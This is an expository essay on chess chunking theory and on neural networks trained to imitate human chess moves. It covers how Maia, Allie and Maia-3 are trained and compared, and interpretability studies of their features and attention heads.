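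Linhares and Brum asked players, from masters to unrated amateurs, to pair up 20 positions by strategic similarity. Some positions looked alike, while others looked very different but had pieces in the same roles. The experts paired positions almost entirely by role. The novices found only about half of the role-based pairs and often matched positions that looked alike. Linhares and Brum concluded that which piece stands on which square may not be the key information in a chunk.

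Merim Bilalić and Fernand Gobet objected that the experts had only done what they were told, and repeated the experiment with different instructions. Experts mostly made abstract pairs when asked for abstract similarities, but the same experts mostly made concrete pairs when asked for concrete similarities. According to *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (Gong, Ericsson and Moxley, 2015), Linhares and Brum replied that experts could encode positions abstractly and novices could not.

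The objection weakens the conclusion about chunks. A pairing task shows which similarities a player can find when asked, but the player may store something different on first seeing a board. The reply is still a fair point about skill, since telling players to look for abstract similarities helps little if they can't see them. Neil Charness later suggested that skilled players have a wide range of representations and use different ones for different tasks. This would complicate the similarity criterion, because the same master could treat two positions as alike in one task and different in another.

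Lane and Chang (2018), in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, found that players who knew more about chess remembered positions better, even after allowing for experience. That is hard to explain if memory depends only on how many patterns a player has seen. But it doesn't show that chunks leave out location, because conceptual knowledge could help players remember a position in other ways.

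### The argument over Chase and Simon's data

Linhares and Freitas (2010) disputed the original evidence for chunks in *Questioning Chase and Simon's (1973) "Perception in Chess"*. They described chess as a game of abstractions, such as pressure and open files, and criticised computer models for relying on rote memory. They proposed that players recognise experiences rather than patterns of pieces.

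Linhares and Freitas also reanalysed Chase and Simon's results. Chase and Simon had found nearly the same relations between pieces within a master's chunks and a beginner's. But a beginner should have hardly any chess chunks in long-term memory. Linhares and Freitas argued that if the relations are the same with or without stored chunks, we can't use them to infer what the stored chunks contain. They dismissed 20 pages of Chase and Simon's results as invalid, on the grounds that the master and the beginner had performed indistinguishably.

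Lane and Gobet (2011), in *Perception in chess and beyond*, showed that this last claim was wrong. In the copying task, the average gap between pieces from different glances was 2.8 seconds for the master, 3.2 for the Class A player and 3.5 for the beginner, a statistically significant difference. The master also recalled more and larger chunks. However, they accepted that the relations within chunks didn't differ with skill. They took this to mean that all three players used the same perceptual building blocks, which the master combined into larger units. That interpretation is reasonable, but if it is right, these relations don't reveal knowledge specific to chess.

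The two sides also argued about whether moving every piece by the same amount changes a position. Linhares and Freitas reported that experts said shifting one endgame "means nothing, it's the very same position". Lane and Gobet disagreed, because moving the pieces in that endgame down and to the left leaves Black with no legal move, which makes the game a draw instead of a win for White.

Lane and Gobet's other example is a smothered mate, in which a king's own pieces block its escape. Black has a king on b8, a rook on c8 and pawns on a7 and b7, while White has a knight on c7 and a queen on f4. The knight moves to a6, so that both it and the queen give check, and the black king has to go to a8. White then sacrifices the queen on b8, the rook captures it, and the knight returns to c7 with checkmate. The combination works only because the king is trapped in the corner, and the king could escape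 if the whole group were shifted towards the centre. They also cite a study in which players who had learned this pattern could not transfer it to its mirror image.

These examples show why a player would benefit from remembering squares, but not that players' chunks always include them. A relational chunk could represent the smothered mate if it recorded that the king was in a corner. Lane and Gobet also concede that small tactical patterns are a problem for location coding. Someone who learns that a white pawn on d4 can capture a black knight on e5 should be able to apply this to a pawn on e4 and a knight on f5, but CHREST's chunks do not naturally generalise this way. Lane and Gobet suggest that small changes to the model would let them.

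### Chunks in people who don't play chess

Gong and colleagues tested whether the relations within chunks depend on chess knowledge. One of them, Anders Ericsson, had proposed a rival to chunking theory. They compared 25 rated players with 25 people of similar age and education who couldn't correctly describe how a knight or a pawn moves. The players' United States federation ratings ran from 411 to 2166, with an average of about 1680, so the sample had no masters.

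Each participant saw a board on a computer for five seconds and then rebuilt it, five times for each board. There were two game positions and two random ones. Gong and colleagues also used one-second presentations but did not analyse them in the paper.

They identified chunks with what they call the repeated-recall technique. Pieces counted as one chunk if a participant placed them consecutively in both of the first two attempts, in any order. A single piece put in the same place both times also counted as a chunk. For example, if someone places a king, a rook and three pawns one after another, then places the pawns before the king and rook on the second attempt, the five pieces still form one chunk, even if the person paused for three seconds before the rook.

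This method avoids the two-second boundary, which may be misleading for older people who place pieces more slowly. In one case it found a single chunk of six pieces where the timing method found three chunks. Gong and colleagues also used chunks from one game position to predict how many pieces the same person would recall from the other. The timing method accounted for 15% of the variation between people. Adding the repeated-recall measures raised this to 62%, and it was still 61% after the timing measures were removed. However, participants may form new groups while rebuilding the board the first time, so some chunks may not come from earlier experience.

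The table shows the main results for game positions. The last column gives the correlation with rating among the 25 players, after allowing for age.

| | Players | Non-players | Correlation with rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chunks | 2.74* | 1.02 | 0.29 |
| Pieces in the largest chunk | 4.56* | 2.60 | 0.60* |
| All relations per successive pair within a chunk | 2.81 | 2.66 | 0.05 |
| Attack or defence relations per pair | 0.47* | 0.23 | 0.20 |
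| Chunks recalled in a changed order | 82%* | 33% | 0.24 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant group difference or correlation. On random positions, the number of chunks and the size of the largest chunk did not differ significantly between players and non-players, and neither measure correlated significantly with rating.

The third row supports part of Linhares and Freitas's criticism. For both groups combined, successive pieces had an average of 2.74 relations within a chunk and 1.18 across a boundary. Chess knowledge made no significant difference to this pattern. People who can't play also group pieces of the same type or colour that stand close together. Chase and Simon's contrast between short and long gaps is therefore good evidence that people group pieces, but not that the groups come from playing chess.

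The difference in attack and defence relations is better evidence of chess knowledge. Among chunks of two or more pieces, 63% of players' chunks contained at least one such relation, compared with 36% of non-players'. Players also varied the order in which they recalled a group, which suggests that they remembered it as more than a fixed sequence. Among the players, the size of the largest chunk varied significantly with rating, but the presence of these relations did not. The results therefore do not establish Gong and colleagues' conclusion that higher-rated players encode more of them, though with 25 players and two boards, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

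These results don't settle whether chunks are tied to squares, because Gong and colleagues did not move any groups of pieces to other squares. A chunk could contain a pawn on d2 and a bishop on e3 because the pawn defends the bishop, and still be useless for recognising the same pair elsewhere on the board.

### Two predictions for a network

Researchers can run this missing test on a network, because they can measure a single feature's response as they move the pieces. If the feature records squares, it should stop responding when the same group moves to other squares, but if it records relations, it should keep responding as long as the attack or defence holds.

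In Position A, White's rook on c1 and Black's bishop on c6 are in the same column, but White's knight on c3 stands between them. If the knight moves to e4, the rook attacks the bishop. A location-bound unit for this rook and bishop should respond before and after the knight moves, because the rook and bishop stay on their squares. It should stop responding if the researcher moves both pieces to another column. A relational unit for a rook attacking a bishop should respond only after the knight moves, and it should also respond in any other column where no piece stands between them.

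The researcher also needs to keep the rest of the board realistic. Otherwise the response might weaken just because the position is unusual, much as players might have ignored Saariluoma's swapped quarters. A network like Maia-3 keeps separate numbers for each square, so the response may move with the pieces. The researcher would then have to check the numbers for the pieces' new squares.

Without such a test, it's easy to mistake a unit that records squares for one that records relations, or the reverse. A white knight on c7 often forks a black king on e8 and a rook on a8. A feature that is active in many of these positions might represent forks in general, or only a knight on c7 with the king and rook on their starting squares.

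## How networks are trained to predict human moves

An imitation network learns from records of human games. Lichess publishes billions of them, each listing the moves and both players' ratings. During training, a program repeatedly gives the network a position and compares the network's move probabilities with the move the player chose, whether or not that move was good. After each comparison, the program adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output.

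### One training step

Suppose Position A comes up in an online game between two players rated 1500, and White moves a rook from f1 to e1 instead of capturing the knight on d5. The network takes in the board and the ratings, which together make up the input $x$, and computes a score $s_m$ for every legal move $m$. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p(m \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{s_{m'}}}.$$

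If $m^*$ is the move White played, the cross-entropy loss for this position is

$$L = -\ln p(m^* \mid x).$$

The loss is zero if the network gave the rook move a probability of 100%. It is 0.69 at 50%, 1.39 at 25% and 4.61 at 1%, so the loss is largest when a player makes a move to which the network gave a very low probability.

The program then works out how each weight affected the loss and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The played move's score should rise in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave that move, and every other move's score should fall in proportion to its own $p$. If the network gave the played rook move 25% and the capture on d5 10%, the step pushes the rook move's score up by 0.75 units and the capture's down by 0.10, even though the capture wins a piece. Over many games, these pushes balance out when the network's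 probabilities match how often people choose each move.

Training Maia-3 took a million such steps, each on a batch of positions. On test positions, its smallest version has an average loss of 1.39, the same as if it gave each move played a probability of 25%.

The Maia networks and Allie, another imitation network, also learn to predict who won the game, which gives them some indirect information about which moves are good. Maia-2 is also trained to predict which moves are legal, which piece the player moved or captured, and whether the move gave check. If a probe finds information about legal moves in Maia-2, that information may come from this extra training rather than from imitating people.

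### Why accuracy cannot reach 100%

Suppose that in one position, 55% of players at a given rating would castle, 30% would push a pawn and 15% would take a knight. A perfect network would assign exactly those probabilities to the three moves. Its first choice would be castling, which would match 55% of the players, and no network with the same input could match more.

The loss can't reach zero either. The perfect network's average loss in this position is 0.97. A network that gave the three moves 90%, 5% and 5% would also match 55% of players, but its average loss would be 1.41. Training therefore penalises overconfidence that move-matching accuracy doesn't measure. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) also reports the average probability a network gives to the played move. This measure rewards overconfidence. The perfect network would score 41.5% here, while a network that gave castling a probability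 of 100% would score 55%.

The highest accuracy a network can reach depends on the information it has about the player. Suppose the players belong to two equally large groups, one splitting 80/10/10 over the three moves and the other 30/50/20. Together they still split 55/30/15. But a network that could distinguish the groups would predict castling for the first and the pawn push for the second, matching 65% of the moves instead of 55%.

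Some of the remaining variation arises because the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position. Monroe and colleagues think accuracy levels off at around 50% for weak and intermediate players, whose moves are simple but inconsistent. Strong players are more consistent and harder to model, so better networks have more to gain there. Larger versions of Maia-3 do improve mostly on strong players' moves, but this evidence is indirect, because nobody has measured how often players of each rating disagree in the same middlegame position, and most such positions occur only once.

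### From Maia to Maia-3

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced the original Maia, a set of nine networks. They shared the design of AlphaZero, which had learned by playing itself, but each was trained on 12 million human games from a different 100-point rating band, with the lowest band at 1100 and the highest at 1900. Each network predicted moves best for players in or near its own band, with peak accuracies between 50.8% and 52.9%. The chess engine Stockfish matched 33 to 41% of human moves, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, matched 46% at most. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish searched made it weaker but did not make it play more like weak humans, as every version still predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves.

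The nine networks were trained separately, so their predictions could change erratically from one rating level to the next. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. It sorts ratings into 11 categories, the highest covering everyone rated 2000 or above, and represents each category with a list of numbers learned in training. The network first turns the board into a stack of 8 × 8 grids, each recording a learned property of the squares. Attention heads then combine these grids, and the rating numbers influence which grids they draw on. The heads connect whole grids instead of individual squares, so researchers can't read their attention patterns as links between pieces.

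Allie doesn't receive a board at all. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, treated a game as a text whose words are the 1,968 possible moves, and trained a transformer on 91 million games to predict the next one. They started from the weights of GPT-2, a language model. For a game with moves $m_i$, thinking times $t_i$ and result $v$, the loss is

$$L = \sum_i \left[ -\ln p(m_i \mid m_{<i}) + (\hat{t}_i - t_i)^2 + (\hat{v}_i - v)^2 \right],$$

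where $m_{<i}$ stands for all the earlier moves, and $\hat{t}_i$ and $\hat{v}_i$ are the network's predictions. The predicted times have a correlation of 0.70 with the times people took. Allie also learned the rules from the move lists. In games made up of random legal moves, its first choice was legal 99.9% of the time, though this fell to 96.6% when the king was in check.

Maia-3 returns to using the board position as input and processes each square separately. Monroe and colleagues argue that networks like Allie waste computation by rebuilding the whole position at every move. They added a component that adjusts each attention head according to the overall position, so that a head can give more weight to, for instance, squares a rook's move away. The smallest Maia-3 lost 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points of accuracy when it used simpler ways of encoding where the squares are.

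For ratings, Maia-3 uses a method adapted from Allie. Training adjusts two lists of 128 numbers, $e_{\text{weak}}$ for a rating of 0 and $e_{\text{strong}}$ for a rating of 5000. The input for a player rated $k$ is a mixture of the two:

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1 - \gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000 - k}{5000}.$$

A rating of 1500 is represented by a mixture of 70% of the weak list and 30% of the strong one, and a rating of 1600 by 68% and 32%. Neighbouring ratings therefore always have similar inputs, whereas in Maia-2 neighbouring categories could in principle have ended up with unrelated numbers. The network receives one mixture for the player to move and one for the opponent, both attached to every square. Low-rated games are the most common in the data, so Monroe and colleagues sampled them to represent all skill levels about equally.

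### Results on the same positions

The Allie study provides a common test set of 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. The set leaves out each player's first five moves, which people often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. The table includes GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI that was not designed for chess.

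| Network | Information about the game so far | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (network closest to the player's rating) | see below | 92 million in total | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | current board | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | all moves | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie | all moves | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | all moves | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest | current and 7 past boards | 5 million | 55.4% |
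| Maia-3, middle | current and 7 past boards | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, largest | current and 7 past boards | 79 million | 57.1% |

The five-point gap between Maia-2 and Maia-3 overstates the benefit of the new design. Maia-3 and Allie learned from blitz games, like those in the test, but Maia-2 learned from rapid games, which are slower. Lichess also rates players separately in each format. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that a player rated 1800 in rapid is significantly weaker than one rated 1800 in blitz, so Maia-2 probably treated the players in this test as weaker than they were. On rapid and other games from the original Maia study, Maia-2 averaged 53.3% accuracy, nearly two points better than the best single Maia network.

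Maia-3 also benefits from having earlier positions as input. Tang and colleagues had left these out of Maia-2 because the current board contains almost everything that matters for finding the best move, and they considered the effect on human choices "anecdotally small". Monroe and colleagues found that adding seven past positions raised the smallest Maia-3's accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, and that going back 31 positions didn't help further. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had already found a gain of about three percentage points from giving Maia each player's previous six moves. However, Monroe and colleagues list Maia as having no history, so it may have been run on the common test without those moves.

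*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports a larger effect for a network trained on rapid games. Giving the network the last 20 moves raised its move-matching accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and adding clock information raised it another 2.4, to 55.2% on the study's own test set. Without either, the network matched less than 48% of moves, so part of the gain may come from a weak starting point.

Including past positions improves Maia-3's predictions most for low-rated players. Monroe and colleagues suggest that the earlier moves reveal something about the player. If so, Maia-3's activations contain information about the player as well as the position. Researchers who want to avoid this can give Maia-3 a position without its history. Maia-3 had some training on inputs with missing history, because the training program hid some or all of the past positions in 5% of cases.

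### How this differs from learning chess

A network like Maia-3 is fitted to a population of players, so its predictions may not match any individual player. In the earlier example, its 55/30/15 split would be wrong for both groups of players. People also have habits that ratings don't capture. Carlson (2026) reports in *Matilda* that earlier researchers raised Maia's accuracy by four to five points by training it further on one person's games, although this took at least 5,000 games per player. The method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* needs only about 20 games because it starts from players with similar styles. *CHSM8* (2026) describes separate versions of a network for 14 top players, four of them historical.

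Each Maia network also trains on far more games than a person plays. Someone who played ten games a day for ten years would finish 36,500 games, about 0.3 per cent of the 12 million used for each network. But that player could also read books, go over lost games and ask a coach why a move was bad. The network gets no explanations, and when a person blundered, the blunder counts as the correct answer.

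Human players have to move their eyes around the board, and their small short-term memory forces them to group pieces. Maia-3 takes in all 64 squares at once and has much less need to compress the position, so training favours grouping only if it improves the network's predictions. Maia-3 might still learn to group pieces, because some arrangements are very common in human games. Gobet and Jackson's two students learned large groups of this kind without knowing the rules, but they had the same short-term memory limits as other people.

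Maia-3 also does not imagine a move and then look at the new position, as a player does when calculating. It passes every position through the same eight layers, whether the move is obvious or would take a grandmaster 20 minutes to find. The lack of search seems to do little harm when predicting club players' moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding a small search to Maia made its predictions five to ten points worse. This result doesn't show that club players never look ahead, because a search designed to find winning moves will avoid many of the mistakes they make.

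Search becomes useful for predicting the moves of stronger players. It improved Allie's accuracy for players rated about 2300 or higher. Carlson had Stockfish evaluate the 16 moves that Maia-3 considered most likely, then trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using those evaluations. Among blitz players rated 3000 or more, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Between 2500 and 2800, it barely improved. Comparisons with and without the engine's evaluations indicated that most of the gain for the highest-rated players came from the evaluations rather than the extra training data.

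Carlson sees this as a division between recognition, which Maia-3 supplies, and calculation, in the tradition of de Groot and of Chase and Simon. These elite players' moves were among Maia-3's 16 candidates 99.7% of the time, which is less impressive given that many positions have only about 30 legal moves. The results still suggest that a network without search leaves out part of how the best players choose a move. This matters for the use criterion because Maia-3's activations must produce a move directly, while a master's first impression may only suggest what to calculate.

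### Playing better than the people in the data

A network trained to imitate weak players can play better than they do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024; a different team from Allie's) trained transformers on Lichess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. They gave the networks only the text of the games, without the board or the players' ratings. The networks then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. Those trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500, while the one trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its training data.

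The improvement depends on how the network picks its move. If it chooses at random according to its probabilities, it plays like a player drawn at random from the training data for each move. Its expected result for a move is then the average of the players' results, which can't be higher than that of the best player. Zhang and colleagues changed this with a setting called temperature, $\tau$, which adjusts the probabilities before the network chooses:

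$$p_\tau(m) = \frac{p(m)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{m'} p(m')^{1/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of $\tau = 1$, the network's move probabilities stay the same. At $\tau = 0.5$, probabilities of 55%, 30% and 15% for three moves become about 73%, 22% and 5%. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the network almost always plays its most probable move. The networks outperformed the players whose games they were trained on only at low temperatures.

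Zhang and colleagues compare lowering the temperature to taking a majority vote. Suppose ten weak players reach the same position, four find the best move and the other six each make a different mistake. A network that copied their frequencies would play the best move 40% of the time, but at a temperature near zero it would play that move almost always. The same reasoning applies to a single player whose mistakes are random. In games played by the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature increased the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.2 percentage points per move, with much larger gains in a few positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

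Voting doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake. If most weak players reject the capture on d5 in Position A because they want to keep the bishop, a lower temperature makes the network even less likely to play it. Zhang and colleagues suggest a related reason for the failure at 1500. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes extra random errors, while more than random errors may separate a 1500 player from a 2000 player. Moves varied less in the data with the higher rating limits, as this explanation requires, but they could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most middlegames. They also stress that the improvement they found came from removing errors, not from new abstract reasoning.

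The Allie results suggest a similar limit at a higher level. When Zhang, Jacob and colleagues set Allie to a rating of 2500 and made it always play its first choice, it performed at about 1800 against players rated 1100 but only about 2260 against players rated 2500. When they added a search whose length depended on the predicted thinking time, Allie reached 2528 against the stronger group. At that level, removing random errors by always playing the first choice did not make up for the lack of calculation.

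In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish this error removal from two other ways a network can outperform its sources, which are relying on different people for different subjects and combining facts that no single person knew together. They tested all three with language models trained on invented facts from simulated experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, but the researchers had made the experts' errors independent. Relying on different experts for different subjects worked when the experts wrote mostly about what they knew.

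Something similar could happen in chess. Players choose openings they know, so the games in any one opening come disproportionately from people who understand it. Chassy and Gobet describe a study in which opening specialists performed better in their own openings. A network trained on the games of many such players could learn each opening mainly from its specialists and so know more openings well than any one of them, although Abreu and colleagues did not test this on chess games.

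## Features found inside networks that imitate humans

An imitation network trains on millions of games in which certain arrangements, such as a castled king behind three pawns, come up often. Gobet and Jackson's students learned to group pieces from about 300 positions without knowing the rules, so it wouldn't be surprising if a network did too. But researchers usually name a feature by looking at the positions where it is most active, so a label like "castled king" doesn't show that the network treats those pieces as a unit.

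### What would count as a chunk

Chunking theory suggests four requirements. To count as a chunk, a feature should:

1. respond to several pieces together;
2. respond more to the complete group than to the sum of its parts;
3. track how common the group is in games;
4. prompt a move.

The second requirement calls for a calculation. Let A be a white king on g1 with a rook on f1, and let B be white pawns on f2, g2 and h2. A researcher measures the feature's activation $f$ on four versions of a position: with both parts, with A only, with B only, and with neither. The king can't simply come off the board, so in two of the versions it goes to another square. The interaction is

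$$I = f(A \text{ and } B) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\text{neither}).$$

Subtracting $f(A)$ and $f(B)$ removes what each part contributes alone. It also subtracts the feature's baseline twice, so the calculation adds $f(\text{neither})$ back once. The activations in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Version of the position | Additive feature | Chunk-like feature |
|---|---|---|
| Castled king and pawns | 2.2 | 3.0 |
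| Castled king only | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Pawns only | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Interaction $I$ | 0 | 2.4 |

Both features are most active when the whole group is present, so a researcher who looked only at the top positions could give them the same label, even though the interaction differs between them.

The test can still mislead, because most sparse features have a threshold below which they count as inactive. Suppose the additive feature has a threshold of 1.5. Its four activations become 0.7, 0, 0 and 0, and $I$ rises from 0 to 0.7, although the underlying signal is still a plain sum. It is safer to also run the test on the value before the threshold, and to check whether the network's output shows the same interaction.

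To test the third requirement, a researcher needs groups of pieces that differ in frequency but not in structure. The mirror image of White's kingside castled position has the king on b1, a rook on c1 and pawns on a2, b2 and c2. The pieces defend one another in the same way in both versions, but in the games that Gobet and Simon checked, White's king was about eight times as likely to be on the kingside as on the queenside after 20 moves. If the network learned its groups from exposure, the interaction should be stronger for the kingside version.

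To test the fourth requirement, the researcher strengthens or removes the feature and checks whether the move probabilities change. This is feasible, since Jiao and colleagues improved Maia-2's choice of move by amplifying sparse features.

### Sparse features in Maia-3

Monroe and colleagues looked for sparse features in Maia-3 with a transcoder. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce what one part of a layer does, here the part that reworks each square's numbers separately. It receives the same input $x$ and predicts the output $y$ in two steps:

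$$a = \max(0,\; Wx + b - \tau), \qquad \hat{y} = Va + c.$$

The list $a$ holds the features' activations, and $\tau$ holds a learned threshold for each feature. Training also adjusts the values of all the other symbols on the right-hand side except the input. It reduces the difference between $\hat{y}$ and $y$ while penalising active features, so the transcoder uses only a few at a time.

Monroe and colleagues trained their transcoder on blitz games from July 2019, using the fourth and fifth of the eight layers in an earlier version of Maia-3. They used only two layers to save computation, and chose these two because early trials suggested they were the easiest to interpret. Features from the fourth layer also help to predict the output of the fifth. The transcoder has 8,192 features, a reconstruction error of 1.6% and a "sparsity of 0.90", which the paper doesn't define. If sparsity is the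 share of features that are inactive, then around 800 are active on each square, far more than the three or so chunks that a player can hold in short-term memory.

Maia-3 keeps separate numbers for each square, so every feature has 64 activations per position. This lets a researcher see which squares activate a feature, as well as which positions do. Monroe and colleagues report that they couldn't interpret some features from the positions that activated them most strongly, but could once they saw the squares.

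They say that many features correspond to tactics such as forks and pins. (A pinned piece can't move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it.) To give a fair sample, they annotated the first 20 features from each layer, since the features are in arbitrary order. Of the 38 features with a published description, six are labeled "not interpretable" and one is only partly interpretable. Two of the rest represent pins: a knight pinned by a bishop, and a knight or bishop on the edge of the board pinned to a rook. None represents a fork, so the fork features must come from outside this sample.

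Most of the descriptions concern how one piece or square relates to the pieces around it. One feature marks squares from which a knight can give check. Another marks b3, b6, f3 or f6 in the opening when no pawn supports the square, the kind of weakness Flohr saw on f6 in Position A. Others mark a king in danger of checkmate on its back row, or a good square for a knight in positions from the Queen's Gambit. At least four involve three or more pieces. The clearest of these marks an enemy knight that a bishop attacks and an enemy bishop defends. In Position A, for example, White's bishop on a2 attacks the knight on d5 and Black's bishop on c6 defends it.

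That feature looks relational, while the one for b3, b6, f3 and f6 looks tied to squares. But the descriptions are the researchers' summaries of the strongest activations, and a feature may respond to something else when it is less active. Monroe and colleagues call their interpretability results preliminary. They did not compare any group with its parts, relate features to how often groups occur, or change a feature to see how it affected the move. They also did not report whether the same features reappear when training restarts from another random seed.

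### Attention by geometry and by content

A transformer needs some way to combine information from different squares before it can represent a group. In Maia-3 the attention heads do this, and each head scores how strongly square $i$ should draw on square $j$ by adding two parts:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \sum_t c_t\, T_t(i,j).$$

The first part depends on content because the lists $q_i$ and $k_j$, each of length $d$, come from the numbers stored for the two squares, which encode what stands on them, among other things. The second part adjusts a head to the overall position by mixing shared 64 × 64 patterns $T_t$, with weights $c_t$ that the network calculates from the whole board.

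Monroe and colleagues give the example of a white rook on c1. The content part picks out important pieces anywhere on the board, and the geometric part picks out squares the rook could reach on an open board. Added together, the two parts pick out a pinned black knight on c5.

To test whether this division holds in general, they calculated both parts on 30,000 positions. They measured how well the scores from one square to all the others correlated, first for the same square in different positions and then for different squares in the same position.

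| Average correlation | Geometric part | Content part |
|---|---|---|
| Same square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The geometric part depends mostly on which square receives the information and changes fairly little between positions. The content part depends mostly on the position and is similar for every square in it. Maia-3 therefore has the parts needed for a relational unit, because a head can combine "a rook's move away" with "an important piece" wherever the rook stands. But the correlations are averages over all the heads, so they don't show that any head combines pieces into a familiar group.

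Monroe and colleagues call the shared patterns $T_t$ "templates". These are grids of attention scores and are unrelated to the templates of Gobet and Simon, which describe an arrangement of pieces and have slots.

### A head that looked like a fork detector

David Litman, who also wrote *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied one attention head in the smallest Maia-3 in much more detail. Litman set the rating to 2700 and collected 500 Lichess positions in which a knight could attack the king and queen at once from a square where it could not be captured.

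Litman (2026), in *Fork around and find out part 1*, looked for the layer at which the network selects the fork. The method, called the logit lens, converts the running total at an intermediate layer straight into move scores, skipping the remaining layers. The fork's score usually started low and then jumped at the attention step of the sixth layer. One head in that step stood out. In an example position, 23.8% of this head's attention from the knight's square went to the square where the fork would take place, compared with 1.6% if it were spread evenly over the 64 squares.

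The network might settle on all good moves in the sixth layer, not just forks. In *Fork around and find out part 2*, Litman therefore compared the forks with other moves and with altered versions of the same positions. Litman deleted the enemy queen to leave only the check, and moved the enemy king out of the knight's reach to leave only the attack on the queen. The table shows how often the move's score first passed 2.5 at that attention step.

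| Move | First passed 2.5 at this step |
|---|---|
| Fork of king and queen | 92% |
| Check only | about 70% |
| Attack on the queen only | 32% |
| Neither | 6% |
| Second-best move in the original position | 18% |

Second-best moves showed no such concentration, so the network doesn't choose moves in general at this step. About 70% of the moves that merely gave check passed the threshold at this step, although only 34% of them were still the network's first choice. Litman concluded that the step probably deals with forcing moves, which the opponent has to answer at once.

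Litman then calculated the same interaction as in the castled-king example, with the king and queen as the two parts and the move's score in place of a feature's activation. $I$ stayed near zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 at the end. This calculation is the closest thing to a direct test of a chunk in a chess network. Litman took the result to mean that the network mostly builds a fork from its parts, although in Litman's own experience a fork "pops" into awareness whole.

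An interaction of 1.5 is not negligible, however. Scores pass through the softmax formula, so adding 1.5 to one move's score multiplies its odds against all the others by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. A real fork is also worth more than the sum of its parts. A check alone or an attack on the queen alone usually wins nothing, because the opponent can respond, but the two together win the queen. Any network that plays forks well should therefore show some interaction in its final scores, whether or not it has a stored unit for forks. The near-zero values in earlier layers are also hard to interpret, because the logit lens detects only information already in the form the output uses and would miss a fork unit in any other form.

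Ablating the head lowered the fork's score by an average of 2.94, while ablating any other head in that layer changed it by at most 0.14. Without the head, the fork stopped being the network's first choice in 62 of 100 positions, compared with 11 or fewer for each of the other heads. The head clearly mattered for these moves, and at this point it looked like a fork detector.

But every fork in the study was a knight move, and the head's geometric pattern closely resembles a knight's move. A check with another piece used 250 positions in which a pawn forked the king and queen. Removing the head raised the fork's score by an average of 0.10, so the head plays almost no role in forks in general.

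The next table shows the results of further tests on knight moves. Positive numbers mean the head raises the move's score, and negative numbers mean the head lowers it. An "empty" attack creates no real threat. A quiet move attacks nothing new.

| Type of move | Effect of the head |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | +2.94 |
| Preferred knight move with a real threat | +0.67 |
| Preferred quiet knight move | +0.30 |
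| Empty knight attack on a pawn | +0.11 |
| Empty knight attack on a bishop | +0.01 |
| Empty knight attack on a rook | −0.13 |
| Empty knight attack on the queen | −0.56 |
| Rejected knight move with a real threat | −0.27 |
| Rejected quiet knight move | −0.78 |
| Pawn fork of king and queen | −0.10 |

The head seems to evaluate knight moves. It raises the scores of those that threaten something, most of all those that win the queen, and lowers the scores of those that achieve nothing. Apart from the forks, its largest effect is on rejected quiet moves, such as taking a knight off a good central square for no reason. It lowers their scores nearly three times as much as those of rejected attacking moves. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* describes this as suppressing "aimless" knight moves.

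Some of this pattern follows from how the moves were sorted. "Preferred" moves were the network's first choice, and "rejected" moves were ones it ranked low and gave a probability of 2% or less. Any head that contributes to the choice between knight moves will therefore tend to raise the preferred moves and lower the rejected ones. Sorting the moves by an independent measure of quality, such as Stockfish's evaluations, would avoid this circularity. The contrast between quiet and attacking moves is less affected, because the network rejected both kinds. The result for empty attacks is also less affected, because those moves were sorted by what the knight attacked.

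The study shows how a feature can be mislabeled. The evidence for a fork detector included a sharp jump at one layer, several controls and a large causal effect, but a single change of piece overturned it. A knight fork also differs from most of the chunks that Chase and Simon found, which rarely included the pieces under attack. Even a large interaction for forks would not have shown that the network stores a castled king as a unit.

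### Do masters also suppress bad moves?

This head may do for knight moves what a master's intuition does for all moves. De Groot's masters seemed to differ from weaker players less in how far they calculated than in how quickly they saw what was worth considering. *Searching for memories, Sudoku, implicit check-bits* similarly describes experts as using fast, unconscious pattern recognition to narrow down the moves they examine, but it presents no data of its own.

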